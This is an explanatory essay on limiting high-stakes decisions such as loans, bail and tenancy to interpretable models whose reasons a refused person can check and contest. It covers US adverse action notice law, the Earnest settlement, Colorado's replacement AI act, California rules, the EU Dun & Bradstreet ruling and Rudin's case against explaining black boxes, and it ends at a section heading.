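# Restricting high-stakes AI to legible grounds so that its decisions can be contested

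## What legible grounds are and how they let a person challenge a decision

Banks, employers, courts and public agencies use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, bail or a benefit. A predictive model turns recorded facts about a person (its inputs, or features) into a score, usually an estimate of how likely some outcome is, such as failure to repay a loan. The institution then compares the score with a threshold. Older models were often short lists of factors with points attached. Newer ones may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that not even their developers can follow, but they predict better on some tasks. One proposal is to permit only models whose actual grounds the institution can state when a decision has serious consequences, so that the person affected can find a mistake and get it corrected.

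Legible grounds are the factors that actually produced a decision, stated so that the affected person can understand and check them. A lender could give a refused applicant a clear and plausible reason that had nothing to do with the refusal. Such a reason would lack what researchers call faithfulness, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behavior for a particular input. An explanation such as "Feature 212 had a value of 0.83" may be perfectly faithful but useless to anyone outside the lender. "Your card balance was too high" is easy to understand, but the applicant can check it only if she learns which balance the lender had on file.

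Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it corrected if it is wrong. The literature has no settled definition. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of submissions responding to a discussion paper on AI, found that some respondents valued contestability for its own sake and others as a means to something else. Most wanted the same procedures that apply to human decisions, with an emphasis on human review. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define it more narrowly, as information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that the institution revoke a decision. They use "revoke" broadly to include review, correction and a rerun of the procedure. They also distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the outcome, and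 require only the first. But information alone does not give a person the practical ability to contest a decision. Someone who can prove that the lender had the wrong balance still can't get the decision corrected if they can find nobody there with the authority to rescore the application.

Contesting a decision also differs from asking how to do better next time, which computer scientists call recourse. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish the two by what the person believes. Someone seeking recourse accepts the refusal as correct and wants to know what to change, while someone contesting it thinks it was a mistake and looks for evidence. Advice to pay down a credit card would help with recourse, and proof that the lender recorded the wrong balance would help contest the refusal.

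An interpretable model is built so that people can follow how its inputs produce its output, without a second model to explain it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that there can be no all-purpose definition, because what people can follow depends on the field. In practice, designers constrain the model's form. They may limit the number of factors, let each factor add to the score independently of the others, or require the score to move in only one direction as a factor rises, so that an extra missed payment can never help a loan applicant. Rudin describes a spectrum from models in which people understand how all the variables work together to models with only light constraints. A rule allowing only interpretable models is therefore imprecise until somebody decides where on that spectrum a model must fall.

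An opaque model, or black box, is one that people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method computes afterward, so it may not match what the model does.

The usual measure for comparing the accuracy of such models is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two defaulters had credit scores of 150 and 210, and three borrowers who repaid had scores of 180, 220 and 240, where a higher score means a safer borrower. Pairing each defaulter with each borrower who repaid gives six pairs. The defaulter has the lower score in all of them except 210 against 180, so the AUC is 5/6, or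 about 0.83.

The accuracy gap is the difference in predictive performance between the best opaque model and the best interpretable model on the same task. If their AUCs are 0.80 and 0.78, the gap is 0.02. In lending, this means the better model correctly ranks two more of every hundred pairs of one borrower who repays and one who defaults. AUC measures only ranking and does not depend on the lender's pass mark, so it cannot show how many people the lender wrongly refuses or whether a particular refusal was a mistake.

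### Code, general descriptions and individual reasons

One way an institution can be transparent is to publish its model's code and weights, the numbers learned from data that determine how the model behaves. Outside experts can then test the model, but publication doesn't give a refused applicant the reasons for the decision. If the model is large, the experts may not find those reasons either. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) notes that even full access to the weights may not reveal the causal pathways underlying a specific output. The code also doesn't contain the applicant's file, where an error such as a misreported balance would appear.

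The institution can instead describe how the system works in general, for example which data it uses, what it predicts and how often it errs. Huang and Grote place this under justification, which concerns whether it is defensible to use the model at all on the population it will be applied to. Developers often supply such information in a model card, a short document on a model's performance and the value judgments behind its design. A refused applicant who reads that the lender considers payment history and credit use learns what might have counted against her, but not what actually did.

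Legible grounds require a statement of why this person got this result. Only this statement draws on the person's own facts, and she is often the best placed to notice that one of them is wrong. A lender can provide it without publishing anything else. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines the principal reasons that US law requires a creditor to state after refusing credit, and points out that in giving them the creditor highlights a few factors and withholds the rest of the model. Businesses like this arrangement because it protects trade secrets, but it also lets the lender choose what to highlight, and the lender's interests may not match the applicant's.

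### Complexity and secrecy

Rudin uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for proprietary ones, and the two need different remedies. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is proprietary, and disclosure would remove that part of its opacity. A deep neural network remains hard to follow even after its owner has published every weight, so the remedy is a different model or an approximation of the existing one. A lender's four-line scorecard is an interpretable model, but if the lender keeps it secret, applicants can understand its decisions no better than they could a neural network's.

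Other authors distinguish more kinds of opacity. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) separates proprietary opacity, where operators choose concealment, from complexity opacity, where people may understand the individual parts but there are too many for the responsible institution to review. Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarizes, includes concealment, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between the model's mathematics and human reasoning. A specialist may understand a model when the person affected by its decision cannot. Contestability depends most on whether that person, or at least whoever is helping her, understands it.

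*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that technical opacity, which comes from an algorithm's complexity, is a choice, just as secrecy is. Decision-makers choose the algorithm, so they control how opaque it is, and they may benefit from that opacity because it can help them avoid accountability. The paper therefore warns against taking claims of technical opacity at face value, and adds that useful disclosures are often feasible even for models that are hard to explain.

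### An invented loan application

Suppose a lender uses a scorecard, a model that gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. The pass mark is 200. One applicant earns 70 points for payment history, 30 for the share of her available credit that she uses, 25 for the length of her credit history and 30 for recent applications for credit. Her total is 155, so the lender refuses the loan.

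Every step of that calculation is visible, but the lender still has to decide which factors to call the main reasons. One way is to compare her with applicants at or just above the pass mark, who average 75, 60, 40 and 30 points on the same factors. She falls short of them by 5, 30, 15 and 0 points. Her largest shortfalls are in credit use and length of history, so the lender gives those as its two reasons.

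She now knows what to check, so she asks for the balance on file and finds that a card she paid off months ago is still listed as fully drawn. With the balance corrected, her credit use earns 80 points instead of 30, her total rises to 205, and the lender approves the loan.

She never disputed the scorecard, the pass mark or the importance of credit use. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should move a decision-maker by its own standards. One is the kind she had, a wrong recorded fact whose correction would flip the decision. The others are disagreement among equally well-supported models and relevant evidence that the model never took into account. A lender that trusts its model has no principled way to reject the model's result on the true facts. In Huang and Grote's terms, her card statement would be enough to trigger a review, and the recalculated total would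 be enough to overturn the refusal.

A refusal notice contains much less than the scorecard. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official interpretations of Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and a notice may read "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". So this applicant's notice might name credit use without giving the balance on file or the 45 points by which she fell short.

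She could not tell from the notice alone whether correcting the balance would be enough. If the correction had raised her points for credit use only to the near-pass average of 60, her total would have been 185 and the refusal would have stood. With the scorecard and her own points, she could calculate this herself. Freiesleben and colleagues make a similar recommendation for models in general, that people should learn which personal information went into the decision and be able to query the model with alternative inputs.

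### Two lawful lists of reasons

Comparing the applicant with those at or slightly above the pass mark is one of two methods the CFPB describes in comment 9(b)(2)-5. The other compares the applicant with the average of all applicants. Suppose all of this lender's applicants average 100, 55, 35 and 30 points, a total of 220, because most pass comfortably. Comparing the same refused applicant with these averages gives a different result.

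| Factor | Her points | Near-pass average | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 75 | 5 | 100 | 30 |
| Share of credit used | 30 | 60 | 30 | 55 | 25 |
| Length of history | 25 | 40 | 15 | 35 | 10 |
| Recent applications | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 155 | 205 | | 220 | |

In a list of two reasons, payment history comes first, credit use comes second, and length of history is left out. Under the comment, either method satisfies the regulation, as does any other method that produces substantially similar results. A fully readable model can therefore yield two different lawful lists of reasons for the same applicant with the same points.

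In this case the difference does little harm, since credit use is on both lists and she would probably have found the error either way. If the wrong entry had been the opening date of her oldest account, only the near-pass list would have pointed her to it. The lender could avoid the problem by naming all three factors on which she fell short, since the two notices would then differ only in order. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons and advises only that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

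The ambiguity arises because ranking reasons requires a comparison, and the scorecard does not supply one. Barocas and colleagues observe that both methods pick out the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short of other people, which may not be the ones she could most easily improve. Neither method measures how far she was from the pass mark. They add that it is unclear whether firms use either method.

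Shanklin and colleagues favor a comparison close to the pass mark, because a notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and should direct the applicant to where she fell short of qualifying. That is a good argument if she wants to know what stood between her and the loan. But people just above the pass mark differ among themselves, so the choice of comparison group is still open. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue debt) and was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit. The delinquency contributed most to the worse score when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. Credit use contributed most when the comparison was with passing applicants whose delinquency records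 were more similar and who used 27 percent of their credit on average. The applicant's record and the model were the same in both comparisons. Their model added together many small decision trees and is much harder to read than a scorecard, but the same effect occurs in the invented loan, which involves only addition and subtraction.

There are three main positions on what an institution should have to do before it uses a model for decisions of this kind. Rudin holds that high-stakes decisions should rest only on interpretable models, so that the reasons given are the ones the model actually used. Others would keep the opaque model and use a separate method to extract reasons from its output. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) does this by dividing the difference between a declined and an approved applicant's scores among the factors. Still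 others would judge a model by its results, chiefly how accurate and fair its decisions have been across everyone it is used on, whether or not anyone can interpret it.

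## What the law requires a decision-maker to explain

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general law that restricts high-stakes decisions to interpretable models. The US rule on credit refusals comes closest. Whatever kind of model a lender uses, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific reasons that actually led to the refusal. A lender that cannot identify those reasons therefore cannot lawfully use the model to refuse credit. Newer laws in Colorado, California and the EU cover decisions about jobs and housing as well as loans, but they mostly require something else, such as an explanation of the system's role in the decision or a new review by a person.

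### The notice a refused borrower receives

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop creditors from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, religion, national origin, age and several other grounds, and required creditors to give people reasons for turning them down. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB traced the aims of the notice requirement through a 1976 Senate report and later court decisions. Congress wanted to deter discrimination, on the theory that creditors who know they must explain a refusal will be less inclined to base it on an unlawful ground. It also wanted to educate applicants, so that they could try to improve their credit or, if the creditor had acted on wrong or incomplete information, get the mistake fixed. Congress also expected the notices to help competition among lenders.

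Correcting mistakes was therefore one of the notice's original purposes, but the same few lines must also support recourse and deter discrimination. Deterrence depends less on what the applicant learns than on whether a court or regulator could compare the stated reason with the lender's records.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a creditor to explain itself when it takes adverse action, which means refusing an application, closing an account, worsening an account's terms or declining to raise a credit limit. An applicant who accepts a loan on worse terms than she asked for has not suffered adverse action under Regulation B, so the Act gives her no right to know why the terms were worse. The creditor normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to respond. It can send its reasons then or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them.

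To write the notice, the creditor has to identify the factors its system actually scored and pick out the main ones, using one of the comparisons described earlier or a method that gives similar results. It must disclose a principal reason for the refusal even if the applicant can't see what that reason has to do with repaying a loan. The official interpretations give the age of the applicant's car as an example.

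The reasons must also be specific. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to tell an applicant that she fell short of the creditor's internal standards or failed to achieve a qualifying score. Either answer would fit almost any refusal. In the invented example, a letter telling the applicant only that she had missed the pass mark would be true, but it wouldn't lead her to the card balance.

Regulation B comes with sample notices that include a checklist of common reasons. Creditors may use the checklist, but if it doesn't list the factors they actually used, they have to change it or add to it rather than tick the nearest item.

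The creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted, so it could write "age of automobile" on the notice without telling the applicant whether the car was too old or too new, or what the creditor's records showed.

A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps applicants check the records behind a decision. A creditor that relied on outside information, typically a report from a credit bureau, must tell the applicant so. If it used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of inquiries (recent checks on the applicant's file). The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors with the bureau. This is probably how most people would discover that a paid-off card still shows a balance.

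The key factors behind a credit score can differ from the principal reasons for a lender's decision, because the score often comes from another company and may be only one input to the decision. Suppose an applicant's score is low mainly because of high credit use, but the lender refuses the loan because she has been in her job for only two months. The lender has to give her short time in the job as a principal reason. Under the official interpretations, listing the key factors does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

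US credit law gives the applicant much of the information she would need to contest a refusal, but neither statute requires the lender to reconsider it. If the bureau corrects the balance, she can apply again, but the lender does not have to reopen her first application. She can sue over a missing or false notice, or over discrimination, but not simply because the model misjudged her risk.

### When a lender cannot tell why its model refused someone

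Congress wrote the notice requirement long before lenders had machine learning. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that creditors still owe applicants specific reasons even when a complex algorithm prevents them from identifying those reasons accurately. It also concluded that the law does not permit a creditor to use a complex algorithm if that means it cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that a creditor cannot defend itself by saying it doesn't understand its own method.

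A lender must establish the true reasons for each refusal and state them accurately in its notices, whether it uses a neural network or a four-line scorecard. This requirement doesn't prohibit any type of model, but it could amount in practice to a ban on opaque ones, depending on how well post-hoc explanation methods work. The CFPB observed in a footnote that these methods only approximate the model and that creditors must still be able to validate the approximations, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

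Suppose the lender in the example replaces its scorecard with an opaque model and buys a separate program to produce the reasons. The program lists credit use and length of history as the main factors against an applicant, but the model based its refusal on the age of her car. The notice would be false, and on the CFPB's reading the lender would have broken the law, however good the program's reputation. The applicant could lower her card balance, apply again and get a second refusal she had no way to foresee.

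The footnote set no procedure for testing such a program and no limit on how often it could be wrong. A lender with a scorecard can check a stated reason against the points. If the model is opaque, the lender must first decide what to check the reason against, because the program exists to supply reasons that nobody can read directly from the model.

The CFPB addressed the notices again in September 2023 in Circular 2023-03, on the proper use of the sample forms. DS News reported that a creditor does not comply by selecting the closest items from the sample checklist if they don't sufficiently reflect its actual reason. Its example is a lender that lowers a credit limit because of data on how a customer spends money. "Purchasing history" would probably be too general, and the lender would need to say more about the specific behavior that led to the cut, even if the customer was surprised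 or angry to learn that such data counted.

That example requires more than the regulation's text might suggest. The CFPB treated naming the particular purchases as a matter of specificity. A creditor could argue that "purchasing history" is already a factor, and that naming the purchases amounts to explaining how the factor counted, which the creditor need not do. The difference matters most for models that use large amounts of behavioral data, because a broad label can cover hundreds of inputs without giving the applicant anything to check.

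### After the CFPB withdrew its guidance

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew dozens of guidance documents. *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, kept by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists them and includes both circulars on adverse action notices. The National Consumer Law Center, a nonprofit that publishes legal treatises, notes the withdrawal in its entry on *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) and refers readers to its own article on the "continued vitality" of the withdrawn documents.

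The circulars were guidance on how to read the law, so withdrawing them did not amend the statute, Regulation B or the official interpretations. Creditors must still give specific principal reasons that accurately describe the factors they actually scored, and they still can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. They also can't choose the closest reason on the sample form if it is inaccurate, because that rule appears in the official commentary on the sample forms as well as in Circular 2023-03.

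The central conclusion of the 2022 circular follows almost directly from the law that remains. If the law requires accurate reasons for every refusal, a lender can't lawfully refuse people using a model that makes those reasons impossible to give. Losing the footnote on validation matters more, because a lender now has more room to argue that a reputable approximation is accurate enough, and an applicant has no official statement to cite in reply.

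The 2026 changes to Regulation B came from a proposal the CFPB made in November 2025. The proposal covered disparate impact (practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group), statements that discourage people from applying, and special lending programs for disadvantaged groups, but it did not change the notice rules.

Enforcement has changed more than the text of the law. Morgan Lewis reports that the CFPB has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. That leaves more of the enforcement to applicants who sue, other federal agencies and the states.

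### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, the Massachusetts attorney general settled a case of this kind after investigating Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances private student loans. The attorney general set out the allegations and the settlement terms in an *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denied the allegations and denied breaking any law, and because the case settled, the allegations were not tested at trial.

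When employees at Earnest refused an application by hand, they could choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. According to the attorney general, various versions of the menu lacked some of the educational factors that the company's models scored. Those factors included the rank of the applicant's school, the type of degree and the Cohort Default Rate, which is the average loan default rate for a particular college. If the real reason wasn't on the menu, the employee picked another one. An applicant whose score fell because of her school could therefore receive a notice that gave a different reason.

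Earnest also used a model to generate reasons for refusing applications. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, the company sent the application to an employee to determine why the lending model had refused it. The attorney general alleged that these employees had no insight into the lending model's decision. An employee in that position could offer a plausible guess, and the applicant could not tell it from the actual reason.

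An interpretable model would have helped those employees, but it would not have fixed the menu. Earnest's refinancing model began as a scorecard, with factors and weights chosen by people, and it used the Cohort Default Rate until September 2017. Staff who can read every line of a scorecard will still send out false reasons if the software doesn't let them enter the true one, so legible grounds depend on the whole process from the score to the letter.

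Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle several allegations, including that the Cohort Default Rate penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones and that the company automatically refused applicants without at least a green card. The settlement therefore doesn't show how much false notices alone would cost a lender.

The settlement's terms on notices go further than Regulation B. Earnest must adopt methods "to ensure the use of interpretable models for credit underwriting". It must also be able to validate each reason on every notice, a stricter test than showing that its reasons are usually right. Both requirements bind only Earnest. The settlement defines terms such as "score" and "inputs" but not "interpretable", so it leaves open how complex Earnest's models may be.

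Other terms are relevant to contestability, though they don't mention it. For each application, Earnest must keep the inputs, the model's prediction and a record of how it used the prediction. It must also keep documentation of its algorithmic decisions for four years. An investigator could use those records to reconstruct a particular refusal and compare it with the notice. The company must also test its models every year for discriminatory results, so the attorney general did not rely on readable reasons alone.

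Massachusetts brought the case under its own consumer protection law, treating false notices as an unfair and deceptive practice as well as a breach of the federal Act. Other states with similar laws could do the same whether or not the CFPB pursues such cases.

### What federal bank examiners look for

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, issued the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) on November 4, 2026. The title reflects the agency's current term for AI, which follows a recent executive order. The bulletin announces a framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of AI. The framework lists credit decisions among the uses that examiners may review, along with payments, fraud detection and customer service. It suggests that banks could apply stricter controls where a failure could have more serious consequences, regardless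 of how sophisticated the technology is.

The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no enforceable standards or new regulatory expectations. Under the framework, a bank may weigh explainability when it rates the risk of a particular use, along with other factors such as the effect on customers and whether the bank can reverse the decision. The OCC's position is that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, although a system's complexity and opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. A national bank that refuses a loan therefore owes the applicant the same reasons as before. The framework prompts examiners to ask about those reasons but gives them no new rule to apply.

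Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that this leaves borrowers unprotected. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group argued that the framework does not address the risk of a model rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. Evan LeFlore, the group's director of AI, innovation and economic opportunity, asked how a bank could call its processes credible if it can't explain why a model refused someone. He gave the OCC some credit for addressing AI at all.

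A footnote in the framework weakens part of this criticism. In it, the OCC says the framework applies more to generative systems, which produce text or other content, and agentic systems, which take actions on their own. Other models fall under Bulletin 2026-13. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* explains that this bulletin is joint guidance with the Federal Reserve from April 2026, which replaced the agencies' older guidance on model risk and leaves out generative and agentic AI. A conventional credit-scoring model, even an opaque one, therefore falls mainly under the April guidance. The criticism applies more strongly to a bank that uses a generative system in refusing loans.

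Phillip Basil, also of Better Markets, further criticized the framework for omitting the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and for being inconsistent about whether AI is a separate risk category. Both criticisms have some basis. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category and does not require banks to define a separate appetite for AI risk, but its governance section suggests that boards and senior managers may set one. That section also says only that they may identify accountable executives.

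In a report the week before, Better Markets had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models, according to NJTODAY.NEWS. Federal law already entitles refused applicants to reasons, but they have no way to know whether those reasons are true. Audits would help more with that problem than a second guarantee, provided that the auditors checked the reasons in the notices against the models.

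### Colorado's change from reasons to human review

Outside credit, US law has been much less demanding. Colorado tried to change that in 2024 with Senate Bill 24-205, which covered AI systems used in consequential decisions about employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and other matters. A company that used such a system in deciding against someone would have had to state its principal reasons, including how, and how much, the system contributed. The person would also have been able to correct wrong data and appeal the decision, with human review where technically feasible.

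The act never took effect. Companies complained that its obligations would stifle innovation, and the legislature replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on May 14. The new duties begin on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the replacement also dropped a general duty of reasonable care and a requirement for annual impact assessments. The legislature thus cut back both the checks on a system's overall effects and the requirement to give reasons for individual decisions.

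Under the new act, a company has 30 days after an adverse outcome to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The notice must include a simple way to request more information, such as the system's name and developer and the types and sources of personal data it used. It must also explain the person's rights to get instructions for requesting personal data and correcting factual errors, and to ask for human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores.

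A landlord might reject an applicant because of her tenant-screening score. Under the new act, she might learn that a scoring system ranked her application and that it used court records and a credit report. The act doesn't entitle her to know that an eviction case was the deciding factor. If the case belonged to another person with the same name, she could still find the mistake by requesting her data and reading all of it. She would then have a right to ask a human to reconsider, which the US credit rules do not give a refused borrower.

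The legislature removed the requirement to give the applicant the principal reasons, but the act's definition of that review requires something very similar for the reviewer who hears the appeal. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and training for the task, must consider the relevant available evidence, and must not default to the system's output. She must also have enough information to understand the principal factors the system used to produce its output, although the company need not disclose source code or model weights. If nobody can establish those factors, the company can't provide the review as the act defines it.

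The value of the right to ask for a review will depend on the words "commercially reasonable", which give a company grounds to refuse a review that would cost too much. Companies may also withhold trade secrets if they tell the person they have done so. These limits matter less for loans, because a creditor must still send the federal notice, and can use it to satisfy the Colorado act if it covers what the act requires. A refused borrower in Colorado will therefore have both the principal reasons and the right to ask for a review.

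The attorney general may yet restore the reasons requirement for everyone else. The legislature left the detailed content of the notices to rules, and the attorney general's department proposed a draft on August 11, 2026. *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require companies to describe specifically the principal reasons for an adverse outcome. As under Regulation B, merely citing internal standards or policies would not be enough.

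In some respects the draft requires more than Regulation B. If a principal reason rests on an inference about the person, the company must identify the inference and the personal data behind it. If the reason is a risk score, the company must disclose the score and the underlying data. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord charges a tenant a double deposit because she scored 82 out of 100 for predicted property damage, based on her rental history and credit score. She would learn all of this and could check her rental history, but she would not learn how much that history contributed to the 82.

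The act itself does not list reasons among the notice's contents, so a company could argue that the draft exceeds what the legislature authorized. *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the attorney general's page on the process, lists a revised draft for September 23 and a hearing for October 26. The office must adopt final rules before January 1, 2027.

The attorney general will enforce the act. According to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the act creates no new right for individuals to sue. Someone who receives a useless notice can complain to the state but can't enforce the act herself. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action. ArentFox Schiff puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

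### California and the European Union

California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses must comply from January 1, 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, education, health care and lending. If the person affected asks, a business must explain why it used the technology, what logic the technology applied to her information to produce its output about her, and how the business used that output to reach its decision.

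Explaining the logic as applied to one person comes close to giving legible grounds, closer than Colorado's description of a system's role does. But California's rules cover fewer decisions. They don't apply if a human with enough knowledge and authority makes the decision, and the state's privacy statute exempts much of the information that federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws already cover, so many loan applications will fall outside the rules. Consumers can also opt out of automated decisions in advance, but a business can avoid offering that choice by letting them appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

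In the EU, the right to reasons comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation, the privacy law that has applied since 2018. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and involve no real human judgment. It also gives them the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. For years lawyers disagreed about whether "logic" meant a general description of the system or the reasons for a particular result.

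The EU's Court of Justice settled much of that dispute on February 27, 2025, in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found she was not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach that result. The agency could not meet this requirement by giving her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough.

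The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. The US notice in the invented loan example lacked this information. An Austrian lender following the Court's suggestion might tell the same applicant that she would have passed with no debt on her card. A lender can produce this kind of answer for an opaque model by changing an input and running the model again, so the ruling does not require an interpretable model. It does require the explanation to match the procedure the company actually used.

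The Court also dealt with trade secrets differently from Colorado. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation and decides how much the person may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will add a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. It covers decisions that an organization takes on the basis of output from certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The original start date was August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the main duties for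 high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but relies on the same list of high-risk systems, so it is safer to expect it to work in practice from December 2027.

The person will be able to demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The requirement to explain the system's role resembles Colorado's act. The requirement to explain the main elements could come close to requiring principal reasons, but until courts interpret it, a bank could plausibly claim to have met it by reporting that a low credit score was the main element. Regulation B has for decades barred American lenders from giving a similar answer about their own scores.

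## The case for using only interpretable models

US credit law lets a lender use an opaque model if it can state the true reasons for each refusal. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, doubts that anyone can do this reliably. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, she argues that institutions making high-stakes decisions should build models people can read instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. Her main reasons are that explanations of opaque models are sometimes wrong, that interpretable models are often just as accurate, that people can find errors in a model they can read, and that the companies selling opaque models do not suffer the consequences of mistakes.

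### Rudin's four premises

If an explanation reproduced everything an opaque model computes in a form people could read, it would itself be an interpretable model, and the institution could use it instead of the original. So if the institution still needs the opaque model, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that is correct 90 percent of the time and so wrong 10 percent of the time. A refused applicant cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong in her case.

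This reasoning concerns explanations of a whole model. For a single refusal, a lender can still change the applicant's debt, run the model again, and truthfully say, for example, that the applicant would have passed with $1,000 less debt. Rudin replies that several such changes may exist and that the lender can't know which would be easiest for the applicant. That is a serious problem for someone who wants to qualify next time, but a smaller one for someone who thinks the lender recorded their debt incorrectly.

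An explanation can also match a model's outputs while naming the wrong factors. In 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS scores and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so such a model could reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS doesn't use it. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), Rudin, Wang and Coker partly reconstructed COMPAS and found that its scores do not seem to vary linearly with age, although ProPublica had assumed that they do. Once they allowed for this, the scores no longer necessarily depended on race. Outsiders can't determine whether COMPAS uses race while the company keeps the formula secret.

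Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She limits the claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of missed payments and card balances, rather than raw image pixels. Part of her evidence comes from her own work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms her team tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1 percent. By reading the models, the team found faults in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting these improved performance significantly.

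Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, distinguishes noisy from non-noisy problems. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, but one of two borrowers with identical records may repay while the other defaults. Complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks, which she counts as non-noisy. She argues that they have no advantage on noisy problems, because no model can predict the part of the outcome that is chance. Loan default, re-arrest and many medical outcomes are noisy, but whether an interpretable model matches the best opaque one still has to be measured for each task.

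Rudin's argument about errors applies to the inputs as much as to the model. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, many of which someone types in from a survey. If each entry independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 73 percent of surveys with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 5 percent of surveys with five entries. People also need to know what a model leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could read the model would see this and could consider the seriousness of the crime separately.

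The last premise is that companies have an incentive to sell complex, secret models. Nobody would pay for each use of a model short enough to copy onto a card, and the company that built a score loses nothing if a mistyped entry keeps someone in prison for extra years. Rudin sees no solution except policy. But some companies do business without secrecy, as Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, reported in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017). For example, the maker of STRmix, a program for analyzing DNA evidence, gives defendants access to its source code under a court order limiting how the code is used, and claimed 54 percent of the US market. Its developer told her that the business depends more on training and support than on the code.

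### A rule against unneeded black boxes

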